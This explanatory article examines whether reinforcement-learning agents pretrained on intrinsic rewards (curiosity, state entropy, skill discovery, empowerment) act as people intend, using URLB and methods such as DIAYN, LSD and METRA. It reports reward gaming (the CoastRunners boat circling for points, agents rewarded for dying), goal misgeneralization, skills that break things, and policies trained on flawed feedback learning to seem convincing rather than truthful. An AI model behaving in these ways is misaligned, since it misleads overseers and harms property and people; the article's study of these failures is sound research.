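# Whether Agents Pretrained Without Extrinsic Reward Come to Act as People Intend

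## Training without an external reward, and what counts as matching human intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated or real robot body. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of future rewards. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

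An agent's reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that people pick a task and supply a score for it, such as points in a game or the forward speed of a robot. Writing a good score takes expertise, and an agent trained on one often does badly when the task changes. Researchers have therefore borrowed an approach from language and image models, which learn first from broad unlabelled data and adapt to particular tasks later. The agent first learns from an intrinsic reward, a score it computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what would happen next. It is given a task only afterwards. The first phase is called reward-free pretraining, and papers often call the whole approach unsupervised reinforcement learning. Since the intrinsic reward does not measure what people want, researchers disagree about how closely the resulting behaviour will match human intent.

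### The two-phase protocol

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, or *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), defined a standard version of the procedure. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane (stand, walk, flip, run), a four-legged robot (stand, walk, jump, run), and a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper (reach each of four positions).

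In the first phase, an agent controls one of these bodies for up to 2 million steps. It stores the outcome of every action, and the learning algorithm updates the agent's networks on samples from that store, using only the intrinsic reward. The researchers save copies of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. In the second phase, fine-tuning, they take a saved copy, empty the store and train for 100,000 steps on the extrinsic reward of a single task. They repeat this from the same saved copy for each task. The longest pretraining run is 20 times as long as fine-tuning on one task. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the general form as M steps without access to any reward function, followed by N steps on a task, with N much smaller than M.

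The imbalance is deliberate, because Laskin and colleagues assume that the agent can have unlimited reward-free interaction but that task feedback is scarce. An agent's score is its performance after fine-tuning, as a percentage of what the same learning algorithm reaches after 2 million steps on the task itself (the best methods scored between 40% and 70%). Behavior during pretraining does not count directly, so an agent that spent 2 million steps repeatedly falling on its face would get the same score as one that spent them walking, if both ran equally fast after fine-tuning.

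Designs differ in what they carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning. URLB carries over the weights of the policy, along with the networks that estimate future reward and encode observations. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn a world model, a network that predicts the outcomes of actions, so that a policy can practise on predicted outcomes. For fine-tuning, they kept only this model and the stored experience, and started the task policy afresh. Their study is the broadest recent comparison, covering 24 intrinsic rewards on a common system. They also tested the agents before they had practised a task in the environment itself, using task policies trained only inside the world model. On 25 simulated control tasks with body-sensor readings as input, many of the agents matched ones that had trained on the task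 reward throughout. In Craftax, a Minecraft-like game of gathering and crafting that the agents saw as images, the best agent reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task reward.

### The main intrinsic rewards

The eight methods in URLB share one learning algorithm and differ only in their intrinsic reward, so most of the differences between the pretrained agents come from the one-line formula that defines that reward.

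Curiosity methods reward surprise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, divided the agent into a reward generator and a policy that maximises the generator's output. The generator includes a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reward is the squared error of the prediction:

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

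Here s′ is the next state, η is a scaling constant, φ(s′) is the state representation (the list of numbers the agent uses internally to describe a state), and φ̂(s′) is the model's prediction of that representation. The agent gets the most reward where its model predicts worst. As the predictions there improve, the reward fades and the agent has reason to go elsewhere. But the agent can get stuck on anything that never becomes predictable, such as a television showing white noise or leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the representation on a side task, inferring which action the agent took from the states before and after it. Leaves don't help with this task, so the training does little to make the network encode them. Xie and colleagues point out that such methods still get stuck on noise that the agent's own actions set off, such as when it holds the television's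 remote control.

A second family rewards breadth. Let d_π(s) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that an agent following policy π spends in state s. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, studied agents that maximise the entropy of this distribution:

H(d_π) = −E[log d_π(s)], with s drawn from d_π

Entropy is zero for an agent that never leaves one state and highest for one that divides its time evenly among all states. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often the policies learned so far visit each state, builds a reward that is larger in rarely visited states, trains a new policy on that reward, and adds that policy to the mixture.

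Counting visits fails when states are camera images, because hardly any two images are identical. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) gave the agent more reward the further a state lay from its nearest neighbours in a learned representation. State coverage, the portion of possible situations that the agent reaches, then depends on which states the representation distinguishes. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) note that when their own method uses a learned representation, the agent spreads itself evenly over representations rather than raw observations. They also warn that many of these rewards shift during training, so an agent can discover many states and still finish with a policy that stays in a small region.

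Skill discovery aims at a repertoire. Before each episode the algorithm draws a code z at random and feeds it to the policy, which becomes π(a|s, z); the behaviour that goes with one code is a skill. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) maximised the mutual information between states and skills,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

which measures how much an observer who sees the agent's state learns about which skill it is executing. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(z|s) of each skill given the state, and the agent's reward at each step is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code in the first place. With 16 equally likely skills the reward is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance and log 16, about 2.8, when it is certain and right. (The method also pushes each skill to act as randomly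 as it can while staying recognisable.) On simulated bodies this produced running forwards and backwards, hopping, backflips, falling over and what the paper calls "face flops". The four-legged "ant" learned many curved paths, none of them straight.

Mutual information has a blind spot. Two skills that hold a robot's arm a centimetre apart are as good as two that take it to opposite ends of a building, provided the discriminator can tell them apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, blame this for the simple, static behaviours that such methods often find, and they reward distance instead:

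r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

The code z is now a direction, and the agent earns reward by moving in that direction in the space of representations. The constraint limits each environment step to at most one unit of distance, so the network can place two states far apart only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. Over an episode the rewards add up to the net displacement along z, so a skill that only moves around in place earns almost nothing. Park and colleagues accept the drawback that the agent covers the directions in which a body can travel but ignores most poses of its legs.

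Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions and receives a sensor reading n steps later. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Empowerment is measured in bits. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing action sequences, so E depends on the agent's situation, not on what the agent actually does there. In an empty grid world where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one step and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Adding a pushable box raises empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now also decide where the box ends up. If the agent's sensor reading leaves out the box, the gain disappears, even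 though the agent can still push it. A dead agent has zero empowerment, since all its actions have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the principle as keeping one's options open. Eysenbach and colleagues connect empowerment to skill discovery, noting that maximising I(S;Z) amounts to maximising the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills.

"Reward-free" is thus a slightly misleading name, since only the extrinsic reward is missing. Eysenbach and colleagues replace the task reward with a formula they call a pseudo-reward, and the learning algorithm optimises it just as hard as it would a game score. People still choose the formula, the environment, when an episode ends and what the sensors report, and the box in the grid world shows how much the choice of sensor data can matter. The same holds for the language models that now train on intrinsic rewards. *How Far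 Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes two sorts of these rewards, one based on the model's confidence in its own output and the other on agreement among several of its answers to one question. Both are definite objectives, but relying on them to favour correct answers assumes that confidence or agreement goes along with being right.

### The concern, and what "intent" covers

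The URLB paper warns, in a paragraph on potential negative impacts, that agents pretrained without extrinsic reward "may develop policies that are not aligned with human intent". As such robots become more capable, Laskin and colleagues write, they could "inadvertently inflict harm on themselves or the environment", and this could become a long-term problem unless researchers address it early and carefully. The paper proposes research on keeping exploration within a broad set of human preferences, for example by having an agent explore without harming its surroundings. Guided skill discovery, which steers pretraining with some human signal, is one later attempt at this.

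The statement is three sentences long and isn't backed by an experiment. It also combines a claim about the present (policies may not match intent) with a forecast (the mismatch will matter more as robots improve), and evidence for one may not support the other.

An extrinsic reward does not guarantee that an agent will act as people intend. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, crashing into things and collecting points, and never finished the race. An extrinsic reward carries information about what people want, but that information is sometimes wrong. The fair comparison for a reward-free agent is therefore an agent that learned from a realistic, flawed task reward.

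Human intent here means what designers and users want the agent to do and to avoid, including whatever they never spelled out. During pretraining the agent has no assigned task to fail at, but its designers still want it to learn behaviour useful for the sort of tasks they have in mind, and they want the robot and the laboratory to be undamaged at the end. Hardly anyone writes down the second wish. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a wider standard, under which a goal is aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about AI behaviour. The two standards hardly differ for a simulated walker, but they could differ a good deal for a household robot whose owner and neighbours want different things.

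### Three kinds of departure

Behaviour can be harmless but still useless to people. Park and colleagues imagine a pure explorer that keeps finding new combinations of joint angles forever and never crosses the room. Its 2 million steps produce nothing people can use.

URLB's score is the natural measure here, since it compares a pretrained agent, fine-tuned on tasks that people care about, with an agent that starts from random weights. If pretraining gives no advantage, the skills may be useless for those tasks, or 100,000 steps of fine-tuning may have failed to make use of good ones. The twelve locomotion and reaching tasks also cover little of what people might want. A more direct test is to examine the skills before fine-tuning, either by running every skill on each task, as Eysenbach and colleagues did to find their best starting points, or by showing people recordings and asking what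 fraction of the skills they would ever use.

An agent can also depart from human intent by causing harm, either while it is learning or once it is in use. This is the departure Laskin and colleagues had in mind. It can occur even when the agent learns something useful, as when a robot learns to walk very well but damages itself and nearby objects in the process. Falls do no damage in simulation, but they can break a physical robot, so training on hardware cannot assume unlimited free interaction.

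To measure harm, researchers have to list the events they object to (falls, collisions, excessive force, breakages) and count them separately from the task score. The count has to start at the first step of pretraining, because inspecting the finished agent would miss any harm done earlier. The finished agent still has to be checked, because a skill that is harmless in an empty simulator may be dangerous in a kitchen. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* likewise treats the side effects of pursuing a goal and the hazards of exploration as separate problems. The URLB paper mentions SafetyGym, an existing tool that tests whether agents can carry out tasks within safety constraints, but URLB itself has no such constraints. The list can also include subtler events than breakage. *Motif* (2023), which studied agents in the dungeon game NetHack whose intrinsic reward came from a language model, counted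 how often the agents killed their own pets. Any such list covers only the harms that somebody thought of, so it leaves out the unwritten part of human intent.

The remaining possibility is that the agent keeps pursuing a goal nobody chose. For example, pretraining might leave it with a lasting tendency to seek novelty that fine-tuning hides but doesn't remove. Such an agent could score well on its task and do no damage during any test, so neither of the measurements above would reveal the tendency.

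The closest studied phenomenon is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the case where an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal, for instance by avoiding obstacles competently on its way to the wrong place. The agents in that definition have an ordinary training reward, so the failure does not require reward-free pretraining. It arises when something in the environment is correlated with the reward during training but not later. To test whether pretraining causes such a failure, a researcher could fine-tune the pretrained agent on a task, then place it where the task and the suspected leftover goal require different actions, such as a corridor with the target at one end and an unexplored room at the other. The researcher could then run an agent with no pretraining through the same corridor.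 If only the pretrained agent heads skilfully for the room, pretraining is the likely cause. If the pretrained agent blunders about instead, it has lost a capability and shows no sign of a rival goal.

A test like this requires a guess about what the leftover goal is, which some researchers have tried to avoid. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal measure of how far a policy is pursuing a goal, which can search over a class of candidate utility functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) starts from environments with no preset reward function, generates policies that are near-optimal for randomly drawn rewards, some of them sparse, and looks for features that mark a policy as goal-directed. Novelty is hard for such methods to handle because whether a state is novel depends on where the agent has already been. A utility function over states alone cannot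 express the goal of seeking novelty unless the state includes a memory of past visits.

It is also hard to tell an agent that cannot do a task from one that is doing something else. For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the abilities a task requires, then compares actual performance with what full use of those abilities would achieve. A score of 1 means full use, which even an agent with weak abilities can reach, and 0 means performance no better than random. A pretrained robot that has every ability its task needs but scores well below 1 might have a leftover goal, though a low score alone cannot identify the goal or show that it came from pretraining.

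## The case that reward-free training leaves behaviour unconstrained

Laskin and colleagues warn in URLB that, because pretraining involves no extrinsic reward, agents may learn policies that people do not want. They do not explain why this follows, and an agent might pick up sensible behaviour from a reward that has no term for it. For skill discovery, the formulas provide the missing argument. They show exactly what can raise or lower the agent's reward, and none of them includes damage to the robot or its surroundings.

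### Why the objective ignores harm

Written out in full, the mutual information between states and skills is

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log₂ [p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z))]

where the sum runs over every pair of a state and a skill, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. A state enters this formula only through its probabilities, meaning how often the agent is in it and under which skills. What the state is like makes no difference. If someone gives every state a new name, and no two states the same one, each probability moves to the new name and the total stays the same. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, state this as I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f.

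The mutual information between skills and states stays the same when the states are relabelled one-to-one. This has been used to explain why agents that maximise it travel so little, but it applies equally to harm. Suppose one repertoire includes a skill that ends with a vase intact on a shelf, and another is identical except that this skill ends with the vase in pieces on the floor. Swapping those two states turns one repertoire into the other, so both have exactly the same mutual information, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer the first.

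Suppose an agent can reach any one of eight rooms in an episode, its sensors show which room it is in, and it cannot enter the eighth without knocking over a vase. It learns eight equally likely skills, each of which always ends in a different room. An observer needs 3 bits of information to identify the skill (log₂ 8 = 3), and seeing the final room supplies all 3, so the agent's intrinsic reward is 3 bits. If it stays out of the eighth room and uses seven equally likely skills instead, its reward is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Sparing the vase therefore reduces its reward by about 0.19 bits, and no other term in the formula offsets the loss.

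The example follows a general rule. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows that an agent's average reward under this kind of objective is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable options it has. Under some designs, a careful agent loses slightly more reward. Eysenbach and colleagues fix the number of skills and keep them all equally likely, so an agent with eight skills and seven permitted rooms must send two skills to the same room. It then earns 2.75 bits, a loss of a quarter of a bit.

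These are small amounts, and they shrink as the agent has more rooms to choose from. An agent that avoids one room in a hundred loses about 0.01 bits, while one that avoids half of all rooms loses a full bit. A loss of 0.01 bits may well be less than the noise in training, in which case the vase's survival depends on chance. A small penalty from people would be enough to change the agent's behaviour. In the eight-room case, any penalty that averages more than 0.19 bits per episode makes seven rooms the better choice. Without a penalty, every difference measured by the formula favours entering the room.

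The reward can also encourage damage rather than merely be indifferent to it. Suppose the agent could enter the eighth room carefully and leave the vase standing. If its sensors show the vase, "eighth room, vase intact" and "eighth room, vase broken" are distinguishable endings, which brings the total to nine. Nine equally likely skills give a reward of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the agent gains 0.17 bits by learning to break the vase on purpose. If the sensors do not show the vase, breaking it has no effect on the reward, so the agent still has no incentive to leave it intact.

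Eysenbach and colleagues derived the optimal solution for their method, DIAYN, on simple grid worlds. The solution divides the cells evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in each of its cells. Across all its skills, the agent therefore visits every cell equally often. If people would prefer it to avoid 5% of the cells, a perfectly trained agent still spends 5% of its time in them. The state-entropy objective of Hazan and colleagues has the same result wherever the agent can spread its time evenly over all states.

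For the same reason, mutual information is an unreliable penalty. The DUSDi method rewards skills for carrying information about a chosen part of the environment and penalises them for carrying information about the rest. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that this does not always keep skills to their chosen part, because the penalty does not explicitly minimise side effects. For example, if every skill knocks over the vase, an observer cannot tell from the broken vase which skill was running. The mutual information between the vase and the skills is therefore zero, so the skills receive no penalty for breaking it.

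### What decides the behaviour instead

Since so many repertoires earn the same mutual information, something else has to determine which one the agent learns. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, argue that it is ease of learning. The objective has infinitely many best solutions, and training settles on whichever is easiest to reach, usually a set of simple, static poses. (Seohong Park is the lead author of this paper, of the 2023 paper with the relabelling identity, and of METRA, so the names of their methods are the easiest way to tell them apart. The 2022 method is LSD and the 2023 method is CSD.)

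To check this, the LSD team trained DIAYN on the four-legged ant, using two-number codes and giving the discriminator every sensor reading. The agent learned to hold different postures on the spot, since the discriminator can identify a code more easily from a still body than from a running one. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged running body, the trained agent ended its episodes closer to its starting state than a random policy did. On a task in which the half-cheetah jumps hurdles, DIAYN's skills gave worse results as skill discovery continued from 500,000 episodes to 2 million.

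Eysenbach and colleagues had obtained running, hopping and backflips from the same objective. The objective permits both results, and details such as the type of code and the training settings can affect which one occurs. One common remedy is to let the discriminator see only the robot's horizontal position. The agent can then make its skills distinguishable only by going to different places, so it learns to travel. The researchers have thus specified that location matters and posture does not, without writing a reward for walking. The LSD paper objects that somebody has to pick the inputs by hand and that the agent then neglects everything except locomotion.

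LSD does without a hand-picked input and rewards large changes of state. It maximises

E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of the episode and φ is the learned representation. The constraint ties distance in the representation to ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between sensor readings, so the agent can earn a large reward only by changing those readings a great deal. With two-number codes, the ant ran far from its starting point in almost every direction. With 16 separate skills it learned five ways of travelling, six of rotating, three poses and two flips. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards in several postures, and also to roll in both directions.

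Straight-line distance depends on units. A robot's readings mix positions, angles and speeds, and the readings with the largest numbers dominate the total. The LSD experiments therefore rescaled each reading using its average and spread over 10,000 runs of a random policy. The LSD paper acknowledges that the resulting skills still depend on the shape of the region the agent can reach in these rescaled units. A different scaling could make another behaviour count as the bigger change.

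Two experiments with a simulated robot arm show how much the choice of measurements an algorithm considers can matter. "Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery" reports that when its algorithm, LSD, was restricted to the object on the table, the arm learned to push, slide and lift it in many directions. "Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery" reports that when LSD ran without that restriction, the arm waved its gripper about and ignored the object. Moving the arm's joints already produced large distances, so the algorithm gained nothing from the harder task of moving the object.

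CSD changes how distance is measured. A transition counts as long if it is improbable under the agent's current skills, with distance proportional to −log q(s′|s), where q is a learned estimate of how likely each next state is. As the agent masters a movement, the movement becomes common and earns less reward, which pushes the agent towards things it cannot yet control. With this measure, the arm learned to move the object without being instructed to. This is more useful than waving a gripper, but it also brings the agent into contact with its surroundings, where it can do more damage. A vase's first fall, for example, would count as a long distance because the agent does not yet control the vase.

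METRA measures distance in time steps, which do not depend on units or on the format of the sensor data. It therefore also works with camera images, where a small difference in pixels can be a large difference in the world. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA learned to travel in varied directions with a four-legged body and a humanoid seen through a camera. They stress that when an agent has limited room for skills, the choice of distance determines which skills it prioritises. Under METRA, the agent gives priority to reaching states that take a long time to reach.

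The number of steps between two states carries some information about irreversible damage. Knocking over a vase takes one step, but putting it back together is impossible, so the distance is 1 in one direction and infinite in the other. METRA loses this difference because distances in its representation are the same in both directions and cannot exceed the smaller of the two step counts. The broken vase is therefore at most one unit from the intact one, while a walk across the room can be worth as many units as it takes steps. This gives the agent little reason to break the vase deliberately, but no reason to walk around it either. Park and colleagues mention the symmetric distance as a limitation in environments where many changes are hard to reverse, and they suggest replacing it with a one-directional distance.

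Human choices enter at other points too. For the camera experiments, the METRA team coloured the floor so that the agent could tell its location from the image. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, note that in OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of simulated environments, an episode ends as soon as a robot falls. A fallen agent collects no more reward, so it learns to stay upright even if its intrinsic reward has nothing to do with balance. They add that URLB uses a different simulator to remove this hint. The LSD team gave most of its humanoid agents a small bonus for each step that the episode continued, but found that it made little difference. Choices that researchers usually make for technical reasons can thus give an agent a good deal of information about what people want, even during "reward-free" training.

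### What unguided agents do

In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) measured how often their agents rolled or flipped over, which they wanted the agents to avoid, and included METRA without guidance as a comparison. With METRA, a half-cheetah that learned from state readings rolled over more than 50% of the time, and a similar cheetah that learned from images flipped in over 70% of episodes. The researchers also declared part of the floor hazardous, and METRA explored it as readily as the rest.

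The hazard test result was almost inevitable, because METRA's reward treated that part of the floor like any other. The flip rates are more informative. METRA's reward does not specify a posture, and a cheetah could cover the same ground on its feet, but rolling turned out to be an effective way to travel. LSD rarely flipped in the image-based test, but it also barely moved, so a low count of unwanted events may only mean that an agent does very little.

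These rates come from three simulated training runs per method, though the researchers are concerned about real robots, which such wide movements could damage. The comparison did not include an agent trained simply to run forwards for a task reward, so the figures do not show that an extrinsic reward would have done better.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues write that agents with exploration rewards can be less predictable than agents with a task reward, and that no safeguard stops them from damaging property or themselves. In *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) warn that a purely exploring agent may be unaware of dangers and may hurt itself or other agents nearby. Both groups recommend exploring within safety constraints. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), which presents a method for learning skills using human preferences, calls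 for attention to the "unconstrained nature" of skill discovery because it can produce unsafe skills.

These statements add little evidence beyond the formulas. Each is a few sentences in a passage on societal impact, and none reports an incident. Andrew Zhao is the lead author of two of the papers, so the statements are not fully independent. The 2022 paper also describes agents as acting "maliciously", which is the wrong word for an indifferent objective. But these researchers build such agents themselves, and they describe the gap that the relabelling argument predicts.

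### How far the argument goes

An extrinsic reward, unlike the rewards covered by the relabelling argument, can change when the intact vase is swapped for the broken one, but only if its designer thought of the vase. An agent with an ordinary task reward for getting to the eighth room quickly knocks over the vase in every episode, whereas the skill-discovery agent does so in one episode out of eight. The agent with a task does more damage here because both rewards omit the vase and only the task reward encourages the agent to go where the vase is.

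Human feedback has its own failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes supervisors who give rewards based on false beliefs, so a policy may learn to be as convincing as possible instead of telling the truth. Simple hand-written scores can also fail. Yang and colleagues tried one that rewarded running and subtracted points for flipping, but it performed poorly, and they concluded that writing a good score by hand is not trivial. A task reward may also lack the information about the vase that an agent needs to protect it.

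A further objection is that most skills may be harmless. The relabelling argument shows that the agent has no reason to avoid harm, but not how often harm occurs. That depends on how many of the reachable situations people would object to, and on how far apart the chosen distance places them. In an empty simulator, practically every skill is harmless. Of the ant's 16 skills under LSD, 14 consist of walking, turning or posing. The proportion could be very different in a kitchen full of glass, but no experiment described here took place in a similar setting.

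The objective also gives some unintended protection. Gregor and colleagues tested an agent in a "dangerous" grid world, where a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square's cells alternate in a chessboard pattern between those where only left and right moves are safe and those where only up and down moves are. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it seldom escapes. The agent learned to cross the square safely and to reach different parts of it. Gregor and colleagues had set no penalty for falling into the corner, but skills that end there are impossible to tell apart, so falling in lowered the agent's reward.

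An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to avoid whatever reduces its own options, which may include some damage to its own body, since a robot with a broken leg can reach fewer places. This makes self-harm, one of the harms Laskin and colleagues had in mind, less likely than the relabelling argument alone would suggest, at least for injuries severe enough to limit the agent within an episode. The agent would not learn to avoid gradual wear, and it cannot learn to avoid injury in a simulator where its body cannot break. It also has no reason to protect a vase, a pet or a neighbour's property unless losing them would limit its own options.

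Researchers in the field could also reply that this supposed defect is the purpose of pretraining. Eysenbach and colleagues seek skills that together cover as many behaviours as possible, because they assume that nobody yet knows what the task will be. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this idea and proves that skill learning with mutual information minimises regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, when the reward function is unknown and the agent later adapts by a particular procedure. It also proves that every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward function.

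That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because "some reward function" includes functions that reward breaking vases. A behaviour isn't desirable just because it is the best response to a reward that nobody would ever set. Designers also usually know more than the theorem assumes. They may not know whether a household robot will have to fetch a cup or open a door, but they know that no one will ask it to smash the crockery. An objective meant to prepare an agent for every possible reward makes no use of this knowledge.

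The reply is stronger where people's wishes vary. Yang and colleagues treat flipping as undesirable, yet flipping is one of the walker's four tasks in URLB. An agent that had learned never to leave its feet would do badly on it. A designer who removes a movement during pretraining because one user considers it a fault may therefore remove something a later user wants.

"Unconstrained" is also too strong a word for reward-free training in general. Zhao, Lin and colleagues discuss intrinsic rewards for keeping surprise low. In a room where nothing else moves, an agent trained on such a reward does best by staying still, which leaves the vase intact. This is a coincidence, because the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a quiet room with an intact vase to an equally quiet one with a broken vase. An agent that only minimised surprise also did poorly on the URLB tasks, most of which require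 exploration. Intrinsic rewards can constrain behaviour tightly, as DIAYN's motionless poses also show, but the constraints have no fixed connection to what people value.

Despite these objections, the rewards examined here contain no information about harm to others. If an agent trained on them behaves acceptably, the cause must be the body, the environment, the sensor readings, the distance measure or the rule for ending an episode. Depending on how fortunate these choices are, training can produce very good behaviour or a cheetah that rolls, and the agent's intrinsic reward may look equally good in both cases.

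The claim applies most strongly during pretraining itself. After pretraining, a harmful skill does no damage unless someone selects it, but while the agent is learning, it practises every skill. In the LSD experiments, the ant trained for 2 million episodes. With 16 equally likely skills, it would practise each one about 125,000 times. In a simulator those repetitions use only computing time, but a real robot would do damage each time it practised a harmful skill, before anyone had given it a task.

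## The case that curious agents end up doing much of what people want

An agent may act as people wish even if nothing in its reward refers to their wishes. Hopeful researchers point to an overlap between what is useful and what is interesting. Reaching a new level of a game, keeping a ball in play and learning to walk all lead to situations an agent has not met before, whereas an agent that fails early keeps seeing the same few. People also do a great deal out of curiosity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) mentions babies, who pick up useful skills by exploring without a goal, and adults who play Minecraft or visit a zoo. *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang et al., 2019) makes a similar argument about control, because infants develop by trying to influence the things around them. If such drives shape so much of human behaviour, an agent trained on something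 similar might do many of the same things. Some people go further and expect a maximally curious superintelligence to be safe.

### Playing games without the score

Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which one agent plays both sides, two robot tasks and two versions of a maze. In the games and robot tasks, the agents' only reward was Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward, which is the error in predicting a representation of the next screen. The researchers recorded the game scores but did not use them in training.

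Although it was not trained on the score, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with a learned representation, and in 70% with a fixed, untrained network as the representation. In some games it scored about as well as an agent trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros. it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged ant began to walk, and an agent with one paddle and two balls learned to intercept and hit the balls.

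An agent that presses buttons at random makes little progress in most of these games. Beating it shows that curiosity leads an agent towards points, but not that the agent plays well. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one.

Burda and colleagues explain the agent's success in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The more bricks the agent removes, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so its predictions get worse and its curiosity reward rises. The agent scores points as a by-product of seeking this reward. When it runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Losing therefore brings little curiosity reward, so the agent learns to stay alive.

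Burda and colleagues removed the signal that usually marks the end of an episode for a learning algorithm, so that they could be sure curiosity was responsible for what their agents learned. Many earlier experiments had left this signal in, and it alone can teach an agent to survive, just as it teaches simulated robots to stay upright when a fall ends the episode. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. (With negative rewards, the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can.) Without the signal, "game over" became an ordinary transition from one screen to another. The agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to the familiar start of the game.

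This is better evidence than a result with the signal left in, but the agents' survival still depended on what each game shows after a death. Song and colleagues found the opposite case. They divided the screen into a 4 × 4 grid, estimated how much the agent's past actions influenced each cell, and rewarded increases in the total. The estimate includes indirect influence, such as moving the ball in Breakout with the paddle. The method failed in games that end with the screen flashing for a few seconds, because the flashing registered as control over the whole screen and gave the agent an incentive to die. The game's designer therefore affects whether an agent learns caution, since a dull screen after death teaches it and a spectacular one can teach the reverse.

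### What the designers put into the games

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the score in so many games because designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at guiding people through a space one step at a time. According to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), designers often fit games to intrinsic motivations, and progress in a game usually increases the player's empowerment. *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, which reports an experiment with 254 players, describes patterns that designers use in open-world games to arouse curiosity and guide behaviour. Designers who understand human curiosity thus put the points where it leads, so the game itself may contain the human intent that is missing from the agent's reward.

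Song and colleagues concede that if experimenters who test agents this way reversed the score, so that every point gained became a point lost, an agent trained only on intrinsic reward would probably do worse than a random one. The agent would behave exactly the same, since it never had access to the score. Burda and colleagues' agent beats random play in 75% of the Atari games, and with the scores reversed it would lose to random play in those same games.

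A supporter can answer that nobody wants the reversed score, because the things people reward usually take skill and persistence. This is fair and probably holds outside games too, since many useful jobs involve reaching states that random behaviour seldom reaches. But the match between curiosity and human wishes then depends on which tasks people choose, and it can fail for any particular task.

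Two of Burda and colleagues' other results show that what a curious agent learns can match what people want only loosely. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, it had no reason to make either side win. It learned to keep the ball in play, and the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through random background colours. The ant learned to walk, but in arbitrary directions, whereas the standard task is to make progress along a track. Both behaviours would make good starting points for further training, but neither quite meets the goal of the original task.

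The choice of intrinsic reward also matters. Song and colleagues trained agents with several intrinsic rewards on 18 Atari games, with the on-screen score hidden. In Demon Attack, agents trained with a curiosity reward scored 69, while those trained with the team's control reward scored 10,294. But in Kung-Fu Master, the curiosity agents scored 3,042 and the control agents 352. The control agents clearly beat agents trained on the score in 8 of the 18 games and professional human players in 7, and came close in two more games in each comparison. The paper describes this as human-level play, which is accurate for about half of the games.

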